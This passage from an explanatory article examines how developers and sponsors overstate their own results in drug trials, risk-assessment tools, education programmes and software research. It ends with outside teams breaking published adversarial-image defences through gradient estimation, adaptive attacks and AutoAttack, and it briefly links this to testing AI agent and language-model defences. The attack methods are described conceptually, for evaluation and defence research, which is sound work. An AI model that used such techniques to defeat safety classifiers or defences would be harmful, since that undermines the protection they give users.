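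None of this proves that the design choices produced the results. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, describe most of the problems as subtle, and say that the only way to test a suspect feature's effect is to repeat the trial without it. They suggest that a company planning a head-to-head trial should ask its competitor to recommend the dose of the competing drug. They also defend sponsored trials on technical grounds, because companies audit their data and randomise patients centrally. By contrast, the nine trials without company funding had nine to 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a difference.

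A biased trial can also pick the right winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone and aripiprazole did, so the direction of Lilly's results was correct on that outcome. Independent funding does not guarantee a fair comparison. Olanzapine also did relatively well in CATIE, a large trial funded by the US government, but critics said the doses were unequal there too. According to MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises*, patients on olanzapine received a full dose on average, while those on ziprasidone received about 30% less than the equivalent dose.

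### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom measured the pattern in the antipsychotic example across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, comparing each trial only with others of the same pair of drugs. For instance, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

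She subtracts a drug's advantage in trials without a sponsor's involvement from its advantage in trials with it. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine with a sponsor's involvement, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without it, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to placebo, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine is therefore 14 points. Across all the pairs, a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, and the average advantage was 0.35. These are standard deviations across trial groups, not patients.

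Oostrom confirmed that companies do fund trials of better drugs, as their defenders say, but found that they also pick weaker comparators. Neither choice contributes to the 0.17, because she held the pair of drugs constant. Any advantage a company gains from a weak comparator is in addition to that figure. Another possible explanation is that sponsored trials come earlier in a drug's life, when a run of lucky results has just got it approved. Adjusting for the time since approval lowered the estimate only to 0.14.

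The cause of the effect is less certain. The doses, trial lengths and patient characteristics that Oostrom could observe accounted for about 4% of it, although the interval runs from −38% to 45%. The effect was nearly as large among trials that used the same minimum dose. This fits poorly with the antipsychotic review's emphasis on dosing, though a trial can be unfair in ways not recorded in her data.

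Unpublished trials seem to matter more. Good results made publication more likely for sponsored drugs but made little difference for unsponsored ones. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. She then estimated that about four trials had been registered for each one with results in her data. If all the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she had found, the effect would shrink by about 90%. She acknowledges that this is a large extrapolation from 77 trials, but it plausibly explains how a company can mislead readers even when no published trial is flawed.

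Comparing industry-funded trials with other trials can hide much of the bias, because the makers of both drugs count as industry. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined 192 trials of cholesterol-lowering statins. Industry-funded trials were no more likely than the others to favour the newer drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a result favouring the newer drug were 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial, although the confidence interval is very wide, from 4 to 93.

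Other comparisons of rival sponsors also find that results tend to favour the sponsor's drug. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarises an earlier version of the Cochrane review, in which trials were 4.64 times as likely to favour a drug when its own maker paid as when the maker of the competing drug did. That figure comes from two papers. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.25 where only companies had funded the trials and 0.16 where some trials had no sponsor, which makes sense if rival companies bias results in opposite directions.

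### After trials had to be registered

Registration requires researchers to list a trial publicly, with its main outcome, before they enrol patients. This makes it harder to hide a trial or to replace its main outcome with whichever one had the best result. Some funders already required registration when, in 2005, the leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

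Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered in advance.

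Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, much like the earlier ones. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome. These trials were publicly funded, so researchers can evidently be tempted to choose a flattering outcome even without a company's money.

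Registration began for all the trials at the same time, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a move away from placebos as an explanation, because about 60% of the trials used them in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. NHLBI staff had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials.

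Harder targets in the later trials do not seem to explain the decline either. Many early trials measured blood pressure or the width of an artery, which drugs can change more easily than they can prevent deaths. But when the trials in the study's list are sorted roughly by main outcome, 7 of the 14 early trials that measured deaths or illness found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. The study provides strong evidence that something changed, but only suggestive evidence that registration was the cause, because the numbers are small and there was no comparison group that stayed unregistered.

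Oostrom's data are more directly about sponsorship. The effect of a sponsor fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the 2005 rule to about 0.07 afterwards. It was close to zero among registered trials, but only 12% of the trials in her sample had ever been registered, and the difference from unregistered trials was of borderline statistical significance. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the fall, including a 2007 US law that required companies to report results and changing attitudes to openness.

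Industry-funded trials have continued to favour sponsors' products even when registered. In a study of more than 500 registered drug trials completed by 2006, described by NEJM Clinician, industry-funded trials were still the most likely to report positive outcomes. Joel Lexchin, a co-author of the Cochrane review, told CMAJ after its 2012 edition that the previous decade's reforms "haven't made any difference". It was probably too early to tell, since most of the trials in the review predated the reforms.

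More recent results still mostly favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 600 trials, 409 of them with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, which would raise both figures. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, the researchers say the results do not necessarily prove bias.

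A company can also register a trial with a weak comparator and follow the registered plan exactly. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed 157 trials published in three leading journals between 2018 and 2020, well after registration had become routine. Industry-funded trials were more likely to have significant positive results and to test the drug against a placebo or nothing. Such a comparison is similar to testing an AI defence against a weak attack.

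## Developers testing their own risk tools, school programmes and algorithms

The designers of psychological tests, teaching programmes and algorithms often evaluate their own products, as the builders of agent defences do. Many of these products vary less from one user to the next than a therapy does, so when designers get better results in their own studies, their skill is less likely to be the reason.

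### Tools that predict violence

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use structured tools to estimate how likely someone is to offend again. With an actuarial tool, the assessor scores a fixed list of items, adds the weighted scores and looks up the total in a table. With a structured judgement tool, the assessor works through a similar list but then judges whether the risk is low, moderate or high. Researchers validate a tool by scoring a group of people, following them for months or years and checking whether people with high scores offended more often than people with low scores.

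Designers of risk assessment tools earn money from manuals and training sessions, and a successful tool can also bring them research grants and work as expert witnesses, according to *'Authorship bias' plays role in research on risk assessment tools, study finds* (2013), a post on a forensic psychology blog. Designers may therefore have a financial interest in good results as well as allegiance to their tool, even when no outside company pays for the study.

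Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, pooled studies of three actuarial tools: the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a related guide for sex offenders (SORAG) and the Static-99. Scores correlated with reoffending at 0.37 in studies by a tool's own authors and at 0.28 in independent studies, which is about 14% of the variance compared with 8%. The difference remained significant when Blair and colleagues left out the original validation studies, so it is not explained by developers testing tools on the people whose records they used to build them. A tool usually does best on those people because its designers chose items and weights that fitted them.

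Two years later Harris, Rice and Quinsey re-analysed the research on the VRAG and the SORAG, which they had designed. They added unpublished studies and avoided counting the same people twice, which the 2008 review had not done. They found that designers and independent researchers got similar results. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

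Critics objected that the designers had not tested the difference statistically and that the AUC may be too insensitive to detect it. The first objection is fair. The second is less convincing, because a later review found higher AUCs in developers' studies. The designers were evaluating their own tools in the re-analysis, but including unpublished studies was an improvement, and the result suggests that selective publication could explain part of the 2008 gap.

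### The diagnostic odds ratio

Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel tried to settle the dispute in 2013 with a larger meta-analysis. It covered nine tools and 104 samples totalling 30,165 people, and included unpublished studies. In 12 of the samples, a designer of the tool had co-written the study.

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend by the odds that it flags someone who does not. If TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, the ratio is (TP/FN) / (FP/TN). A useless tool flags both groups equally often and has a ratio of 1. They counted a moderate or high rating as a flag and found a ratio of 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) in the designers' studies and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in independent studies.

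If a tool flags 40% of the people who do not reoffend, an odds ratio of 3.08 means that it flags 67% of those who do, and a ratio of 6.22 means that it flags 81%, so doubling the odds ratio does not make the tool twice as accurate. A prison relying on the designers' figure of 6.22 would expect the tool to miss 19 of every 100 reoffenders, but the independent figure of 3.08 implies that it misses 33. The difference between the two ratios equals about 0.39 standard deviations, whereas Dragioti and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15 in psychotherapy trials.

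This result is less solid than the two ratios suggest. When Singh and colleagues counted only a high rating as a flag, they found no clear designer effect. The effect also became borderline (p = 0.08) after adjusting for the type of offence, the ethnic mix and the average age of the sample. Designers may tend to test a tool on the sort of people they built it for, and the tool should work better on those people.

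Singh and colleagues also reported that the effect was specific to journal articles, which would suggest selective publication, but the data cannot really show whether publication matters. Only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals, and the ratio in those was even higher, at 8.73 (interval 2.06 to 36.94).

The best innocent explanation is fidelity, meaning that designers follow the tool's manual more closely than independent assessors do. The designers' results varied no more than chance would produce, while the independent results varied widely. Fidelity could explain this, since assessors who all follow the manual closely should get similar results. Selective publication could also make the designers' results look uniform.

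Singh and colleagues tested whether assessor training, agreement between assessors or the timing of data collection explained why tools performed better in their designers' own studies, and found that none did. But this was a weak test, because studies reported that assessors had been trained for only 37 of the 104 samples and measured their agreement for only 56. The result from independent studies is probably the better guide for a prison choosing a tool, even if the whole gap arises because designers make sure the tool is used as intended, since they will not be there to supervise the prison's staff.

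Singh and colleagues also ran the analysis with a tool's translators counted as designers. Translators often become a tool's informal owners in their own country, so they have a stake too, though usually a smaller one. With translators included, the gap narrowed to 4.45 against 3.04 and was no longer statistically significant. A designer or translator had co-written 25 of the 83 studies, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals that published the studies asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors.

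### When only the developers have run the test

Later reviewers have tried to distinguish developers' studies from the rest. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of tools that courts use. AUCs were typically higher in studies that a developer had co-written, but also in studies with fewer than 500 people. The study with the highest AUC for the Static-99 was both small and co-written by developers. There were too few comparable studies to separate the effect of developer authorship from that of sample size.

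Independent evidence was also scarce. Although 27 of the 36 studies were independent, they covered only about 30% of the participants. Seven of the 11 tools had an independent validation. Two others, the Ohio Risk Assessment System and the British OASys, had been validated only by their developers, and the remaining two had no eligible validation. Fazel and colleagues note that most funding comes from government agencies, many of which commission developers to evaluate their own tools. Nobody can measure a designer effect for a tool without an independent result to compare with the developers' own.

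Researchers who study this bias can have allegiances of their own. In their review, Fazel and colleagues give OxRec as an example of a better tool, citing an AUC of 0.76. Fazel and co-author Thomas Fanshawe helped develop OxRec, and the figure comes from the paper in which its developers presented it. The developers followed good practice by testing it on a separate group of people, but they still ran the test themselves.

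Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, limited their main analysis to independent validations with more than 100 patients. The average AUCs for predicting violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. They rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of poor statistical analysis. As with drug trials, a standard quality check did little to distinguish developers' studies from the others, in this case because almost every study failed it.

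New tools often start with little independent evidence. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review, gives the example of the TRAP-18, a commercial tool. Its lead developer co-wrote most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. The reviewers do not suggest misconduct, and they point out that developers are often the people with the expertise to run early studies.

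### A questionnaire that patients fill in themselves

Patients usually fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, by themselves, whereas violence-risk tools are scored by assessors, who can be more or less careful. Researchers check the PHQ-9 against a structured diagnostic interview. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* (Manea, Boehnke and colleagues, 2017) compared validation studies by people connected to the developers with studies by others. Its definition of allegiance mixes allegiance with sponsorship, because it counts a study as allegiant if a developer co-wrote it, or if its authors acknowledged working with the developers or receiving money from Pfizer, the drug company that paid for the questionnaire's development.

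The PHQ-9 has two scoring methods. One applies rules based on the official criteria for depression, and the other adds up the answers and flags anyone with a total of 10 or more. The rules detected 77% of depressed patients in the seven allegiant studies and 48% in the 20 independent ones. They wrongly flagged about 6% of patients without depression in both groups of studies. The total score detected 87% of depressed patients in allegiant studies and 76% in independent ones, and the false alarm rates were again about equal.

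The table gives the diagnostic odds ratios for the PHQ-9 and for the violence-risk tools in the 2013 meta-analysis.

| Tool | Developers' or allegiant studies | Independent studies | First ratio divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine violence-risk tools | 6.22 | 3.08 | 2.0 |
| Actuarial tools only | 5.38 | 2.56 | 2.1 |
| Structured judgement tools only | 8.60 | 5.07 | 1.7 |
| PHQ-9, diagnostic rules | 64.40 | 15.05 | 4.3 |
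| PHQ-9, total of 10 or more | 49.31 | 24.96 | 2.0 |

The differences for actuarial and structured judgement tools were not statistically significant on their own. Both PHQ-9 differences were.

Manea and colleagues found two plausible explanations other than allegiance for the larger PHQ-9 gap. All five allegiant studies in languages other than English had used a suitable translation, compared with six of the 11 independent ones. Allegiant researchers were also more likely to hold the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, before a patient's condition could change much. But the effect persisted when the analysis included only English or adequately translated questionnaires, and when it included only studies that used the same interview.

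Manea and colleagues concluded that they could neither establish nor rule out an allegiance effect, which is reasonable with so few allegiant studies. But patients complete the PHQ-9 themselves, so it is harder to attribute the whole gap to the designers' skill.

### How designers can get better results without cheating

Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, responded to the findings on violence-risk tools by suggesting the neutral name "investigator effect". Calling it allegiance implies that the cause is known, but expertise might explain the effect instead, since a tool's designers may score answers more accurately or be better at planning studies that avoid subtle errors.

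Selective publication could also explain the gap between designers' results and those of other researchers, but only if designers are more likely to leave disappointing studies unpublished. If journals reject disappointing results regardless of who submits them, everyone's published figures rise.

Lilienfeld and Jones suspected that selective reporting of outcomes within studies also matters. Chan and Altman's 2005 study of medical trials found that about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and that the missing ones were about twice as likely to be statistically non-significant as significant. Among trial authors who said they had reported every outcome, 32% had mentioned at least one in their methods that was missing from their results.

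The analysis involves many further choices, such as which outliers to exclude and whether to report men and women separately. A researcher can make each choice in good faith and still drift towards the answer they hoped for. Checking for mistakes can have the same effect, because researchers tend to look for errors in the data or code after a disappointing result and scrutinise a pleasing one less. Even if errors are equally likely to help or hurt the product, correcting mostly the ones that hurt makes the average result too favourable. A team testing an agent defence could introduce this bias by double-checking only the attacks recorded as successful.

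Lilienfeld and Jones recommend joint research by rival camps and a public register of studies, although they accept that researchers could still add outcomes later or combine several into a new one.

### The same school programme in different hands

Developers can reply, like defenders of sponsored drug trials, that they have better products. Education research offers a way to test this reply, because both developers and outsiders have often studied the same programme. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of studies on teaching programmes. They counted a study as developer-commissioned if the developer had conducted or paid for it. Within the same programme, the average effect in these studies was 1.7 times as large as in independent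 ones.

For example, if independent studies found that a programme raised reading scores by 0.20 standard deviations (an invented figure), developer-commissioned studies of it would find about 0.34. The programme's quality cannot explain the difference, because both sets of studies tested the same one. Oostrom used the same logic when she compared trials of the same pair of drugs that had different sponsors.

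The gap could also arise because developers pick schools that are keen on the programme, or give teachers more support than they would normally get. Wolf and colleagues controlled for features of the studies and programmes that could affect the results, but factors like enthusiasm are hard to adjust for because researchers seldom record them. If extra support explains the gap, a school that buys the programme without that support should not expect the same gains.

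Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing findings unpublished. Independent studies are usually funded by a government or foundation that expects a report whatever the result. A developer who commissions a study can withhold it or release only the favourable outcomes. The 1.7 may therefore come partly from studies that were run fairly but had only their favourable results published.

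### Tests written by the developer

Even a well-run study can make a programme look more effective than it is if the programme's developers also wrote the test. Suppose a vocabulary programme teaches 100 unusual words, and the final test covers those words. The pupils in the comparison group never studied them, so the programme is almost certain to look effective. A general vocabulary test might show little difference between the groups.

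Robert Slavin, who co-wrote the study on developer-commissioned evaluations, and Nancy Madden examined this problem in 2011. They call a measure treatment-inherent if it covers material that only the programme's pupils were taught, and treatment-independent if the control group studied the material too. They compared the two kinds of measure in the What Works Clearinghouse's reading and mathematics reviews and found much larger effects on treatment-inherent measures in every comparison. They recommended that reviewers exclude treatment-inherent measures or at least report them separately.

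Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) used the same collection to compare tests written by a study's researchers with independent tests. They found larger effects on the researchers' own tests, and differences in study quality or in how faithfully schools carried out the programme did not seem to be the cause. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations within the same study, where the programme and research team are the same and only the test differs. The gap is large for education, where many programmes have small effects. In Gilbert and Soland's own data, the average effect on an independent test was 0.10.

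A gap like this could arise because researchers write questions that their programme will help pupils answer, and so measure a narrow gain that would not appear on anyone else's test. A more favourable explanation is that the researchers' test more closely matches what the programme taught. A broad science test with two questions about forces would be a poor way to judge a course on forces, and a small effect on it might be due more to the test than to the teaching.

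In a study first issued as a working paper in 2024, Gilbert and Soland tried to explain the gap by looking at individual questions. They gathered pupils' answers from 32 randomised trials, which supplied 54 outcomes, 35 of them measured with researchers' own tests. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on those tests. They also estimated each programme's effect on each question. A programme that improves a general skill should help about equally with every question that measures that skill, so if it helps a lot with some and hardly at all with others, pupils may have learned something specific to the questions where it helped most.

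The effects varied more on the researchers' own tests, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations around the test's overall effect, compared with 0.10 on independent tests. Tests with more variation also tended to show larger overall effects. Adjusting for this variation reduced the gap in overall effects between the two kinds of test from 0.14 to 0.12, so the variation explained only about 15% of the gap.

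Gilbert and Soland suggest that researchers try to pick questions that match their programme but cannot predict exactly which answers it will change. This would make their tests more favourable on average and more uneven. The explanation fits either interpretation, because a researcher might match the questions to the programme to measure it properly or to make it look good.

Some of the unevenness also looks accidental. On one vocabulary test, the programme's average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, but its effect on the word "settle", which it reportedly did not teach directly, was more than three. Gilbert and Soland note that in another set of trials, removing a single question reduced one programme's estimated effect by 40%. A developer who chooses among several plausible questions after seeing the answers could therefore change the result greatly.

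These data cannot show which interpretation is right. Few of the 32 trials used both kinds of test, so most comparisons are between different trials, which may differ in other ways. When Gilbert and Soland also adjusted for school subject, the gap fell to 0.08 (standard error 0.05), which is not clearly different from zero. The larger gap that Wolf and Harbatkin found within studies is better evidence that the test itself matters, but it does not show why the researchers chose that test.

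Whether a closely fitted test is acceptable depends on how people use the result. A teacher who wants to know if pupils learned the week's words should test those words. A school choosing between two programmes needs a test that neither developer wrote. Similarly, a buyer comparing two agent defences should be wary of tests that use attacks built by the defences' own developers.

### The dispute over software-defect prediction

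Computer scientists have had a similar argument about their own experiments. Defect-prediction programs estimate which parts of a software project contain bugs, using features such as a file's length and how often programmers have changed it. Researchers train a learning algorithm on past projects, test its predictions on other data and compare its accuracy with that of other algorithms.

Martin Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall combined 600 results from 42 such studies in *Researcher Bias* (2014). They converted the results to a common measure of accuracy and estimated how much of the variation was associated with each of four factors: the algorithm, the dataset, the input features and the research group. The research group explained 31% of the variance, while the choice of algorithm, which was usually the point of the experiment, explained 1.3%.

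Tantithamthavorn and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2016 and argued that the apparent effect of research group largely reflected other factors, because groups tend to reuse the same datasets and input features from one paper to the next. If one group always works with projects whose bugs are easy to predict, its results will be good whoever runs the experiment, and it will be hard to separate the group's effect from that of its data statistically. After reducing this overlap, they found that research group mattered less than the input features.

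Shepperd and colleagues replied that the re-analysis had used only 21% of their original data. They applied the same method to more of the data and found that the research group still mattered more than the algorithm. Both sides could be right, since the group might matter less than the input features but more than the algorithm. But the original 31% is hard to defend as an estimate of researcher bias, because the datasets and features probably account for some of it.

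A research-group effect can also arise without allegiance. A group that gets unusually high accuracy for every algorithm, including its rivals', would add to the 31% without favouring its own work. Differences in skill at preparing data or tuning algorithms would also add to it. To measure allegiance, researchers would need to record who invented each algorithm and compare its accuracy in the inventors' studies with its accuracy in other studies, as the reviewers of violence-risk tools did.

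## Image-classifier defences re-tested, 2018 to 2020

The defect-prediction dispute was hard to settle because research groups tended to work with their own data. Security researchers have largely avoided that problem with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as cats and trucks. Between 2018 and 2020, outside teams attacked dozens of published image-classifier defences, usually on the developers' own trained models and under the developers' own rules. Few of those defences bear on how people protect AI agents today, but the tests are probably still the best measurement of how much developers in machine-learning security overstate robustness. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked language-model defences in 2025.

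### Adversarial images and robust accuracy

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still gets right. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

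In most of these tests the attacker has white-box access, or full knowledge of the model. The attacker can then compute a gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A typical attack shifts the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times.

### Nine defences from one conference

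*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It covered every accepted paper that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand white-box attackers, who can see inside the model. This excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only to stop attackers without that access. Nine papers remained, including one on detecting adversarial images, which its authors did not intend as a defence.

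Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences deprived the attacker of a useful gradient, so the usual attacks failed even though adversarial images still existed. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to estimate the gradient and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence, which resized and padded each image at random, had kept an accuracy of 32.8% against its developers' strongest attack, and the new attack reduced this to zero. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9%.

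The developers had often stopped testing when the attack became difficult. The team behind the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend's developers had ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradients were too hard to compute. Another team, whose defence switched off parts of the network at random, had tested it only with an attack that took a single step along the gradient.

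The thermometer encoding defence converts each colour value into a row of zeros and ones. Its developers wrote a white-box attack for it and reported 80% accuracy under that attack for a version that also used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial images. They also tried images that fooled a different model, and these reduced the accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so this result was a sign that their white-box attack was probably not working properly. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

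The two defences that survived both used adversarial training. The outsiders measured 47% accuracy under attack for the better-known one, by Madry and colleagues, which was about the same as its developers had found. The other defence's developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16%, so a re-test had little room to lower the figure.

The nine defences were selected by venue, not by whether the attack worked, which limits cherry-picking. Researchers who choose targets one at a time can pick those that look weakest, and readers never learn how many others would have withstood the attack. But nine papers is a small sample, and conference reviewers may prefer papers with impressive figures, some of which result from weak tests. The failure rate of seven in nine may therefore be higher than the rate for defences in general.

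### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Developers' tests appeared to improve after this. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, even though the developers had tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks.

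Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. This makes the sample less representative than a whole conference's papers. However, they published results for every defence they had initially selected, so they did not drop any that held up.

The developers' adaptive attacks often weren't adapted to the defence being tested. Developers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. Some attacks also ran for too few steps or optimised for the wrong objective.

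The k-Winners Take All defence deliberately disrupts the gradient by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. They also tried images that fooled a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack available without gradients. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the disruption by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different versions of each image at every step. Their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

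Another defence, The Odds are Odd, tries to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the classifier's scores shift in a suspicious way. Its developers tested it with an attack that accounted for the noise and reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images. Their attack made the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and this excessive confidence made the images detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed adversarial images to produce scores like those of an ordinary image from another category. The defence then detected none of them, although it mistakenly flags some ordinary images.

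In a third example, an attacker could succeed without altering the image, by resubmitting it until the classifier failed. The classifier had a random component, and when Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered image, it gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% failure rate, 14 independent tries would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one wrong answer.

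The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own and used techniques that were already well known, so a lack of tools is a poor explanation for the developers' results. A lack of skill explains them better, since several members of Tramèr's team specialised in breaking defences.

Tramèr and colleagues also had a stake, since one of them was Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had survived the 2018 tests. But anyone with the model can check whether an adversarial image fools the classifier. Allegiance can influence which defences attackers choose and how long they persist, but it is much less likely to produce a false report of success. The team offered its code or images to the developers of every defence it tested. Those behind one did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

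### One fixed set of attacks on 49 models

A tailored attack by specialists shows that a defence is weak, but it is a high standard for judging the developers' own tests. Croce and Hein (2020) used a less demanding one in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran the same four attacks, together named AutoAttack, on every model without tuning them to any defence.

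Two of the attacks follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, but they measure the classifier's error differently. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth searches at random without gradients, using only the score that the classifier gives each category. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The computing budget was similar to the average in the developers' own tests, so extra computation is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed.

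Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models that had no random component. They used the developers' trained models for 46 and retrained the other three from published code. In 48 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. AutoAttack did not include the developers' attacks, so it could have done worse than they did. If the attacks had been equally strong, the developers' would have done better about half the time. In the one exception, the developers reported 52.81% and the AutoAttack figure was 52.84%. Those developers had restarted their attack 180 times with 200 steps per restart, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

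The table sorts the 49 models by the size of the fall, calculated from Croce and Hein's results.

| Fall in robust accuracy | Models | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point (including one rise of 0.03) | 5 | under 1% |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 | 12% |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 | 10% |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 | 20% |
| Over 30 points | 8 | 57% |

The median fall is 3.9 points, but the mean is 10.6 because 13 models account for over three quarters of the total. Those 13 fell by 31 points on average, and the other 36 by about 3. Only two models fell by between 8 and 15 points, so the mean describes hardly any model. The median is a fair guide to a typical defence, but it does not reflect the large failures, which would matter most to someone relying on a defence. Subtracting four points from every developer's figure would have been about right for most models and far too little for one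 in four.

Madry's model is typical of the smaller falls. Its developers had reported 47.04% on CIFAR-10 and it scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, so they had overstated its robustness slightly but were right that it worked. By contrast, a 2019 model by Taghanaki and colleagues for recognising handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein had retrained this model themselves, and a faulty copy could conceivably explain part of the fall. But for the other seven models that fell by more than 30 points, they tested the versions that the developers had released.

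The highest reported figures were the least reliable. Twenty-five of the models were put through the standard CIFAR-10 test with changes of up to 8 steps. Four of the five with the highest reported figures fell by 24 to 40 points, and the two that had ranked first and second dropped to 17th and 22nd. Anyone who chose the defence with the best reported figure therefore had a good chance of choosing one that had been badly tested. Peer review did not prevent this, since 11 of the 13 models that fell by more than ten points came from papers that leading conferences had accepted.

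Some of the collapses seem to come from a single technical fault. When a classifier is extremely confident, the usual measure of error becomes almost flat and the computer may round its gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. One model's developers reported that it classified 31.4% of images correctly under attack. The part of AutoAttack that uses this measure left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the part that uses a different measure left none.

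Croce and Hein had only just invented that second measure, so earlier developers could not have used it. Some of the gap is therefore due to progress in attacks rather than carelessness or bias. Of the 49 models, 21 had lower accuracy than reported under the attack with the usual measure, and 45 did under the attack with the new one. But an older measure, published in 2017, would have exposed some of the worst cases. Combined with a standard gradient attack, it reduced the accuracy of the 31.4% model to below 2% and that of the Taghanaki model to zero.

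Hein had also helped develop one of the 49 models, and its robust accuracy fell by only 0.36 points. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single model, but it suggests that people who know how to attack classifiers may report more accurate figures for their own defences.

Sampling error could explain a few of the smallest falls, because some developers had tested only a subset of the images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. But sampling error cannot explain why almost every difference went the same way. A fall of a few points can also mean a large proportional rise in errors. One digit classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 97.35% to 90.85%, which more than tripled its error rate.

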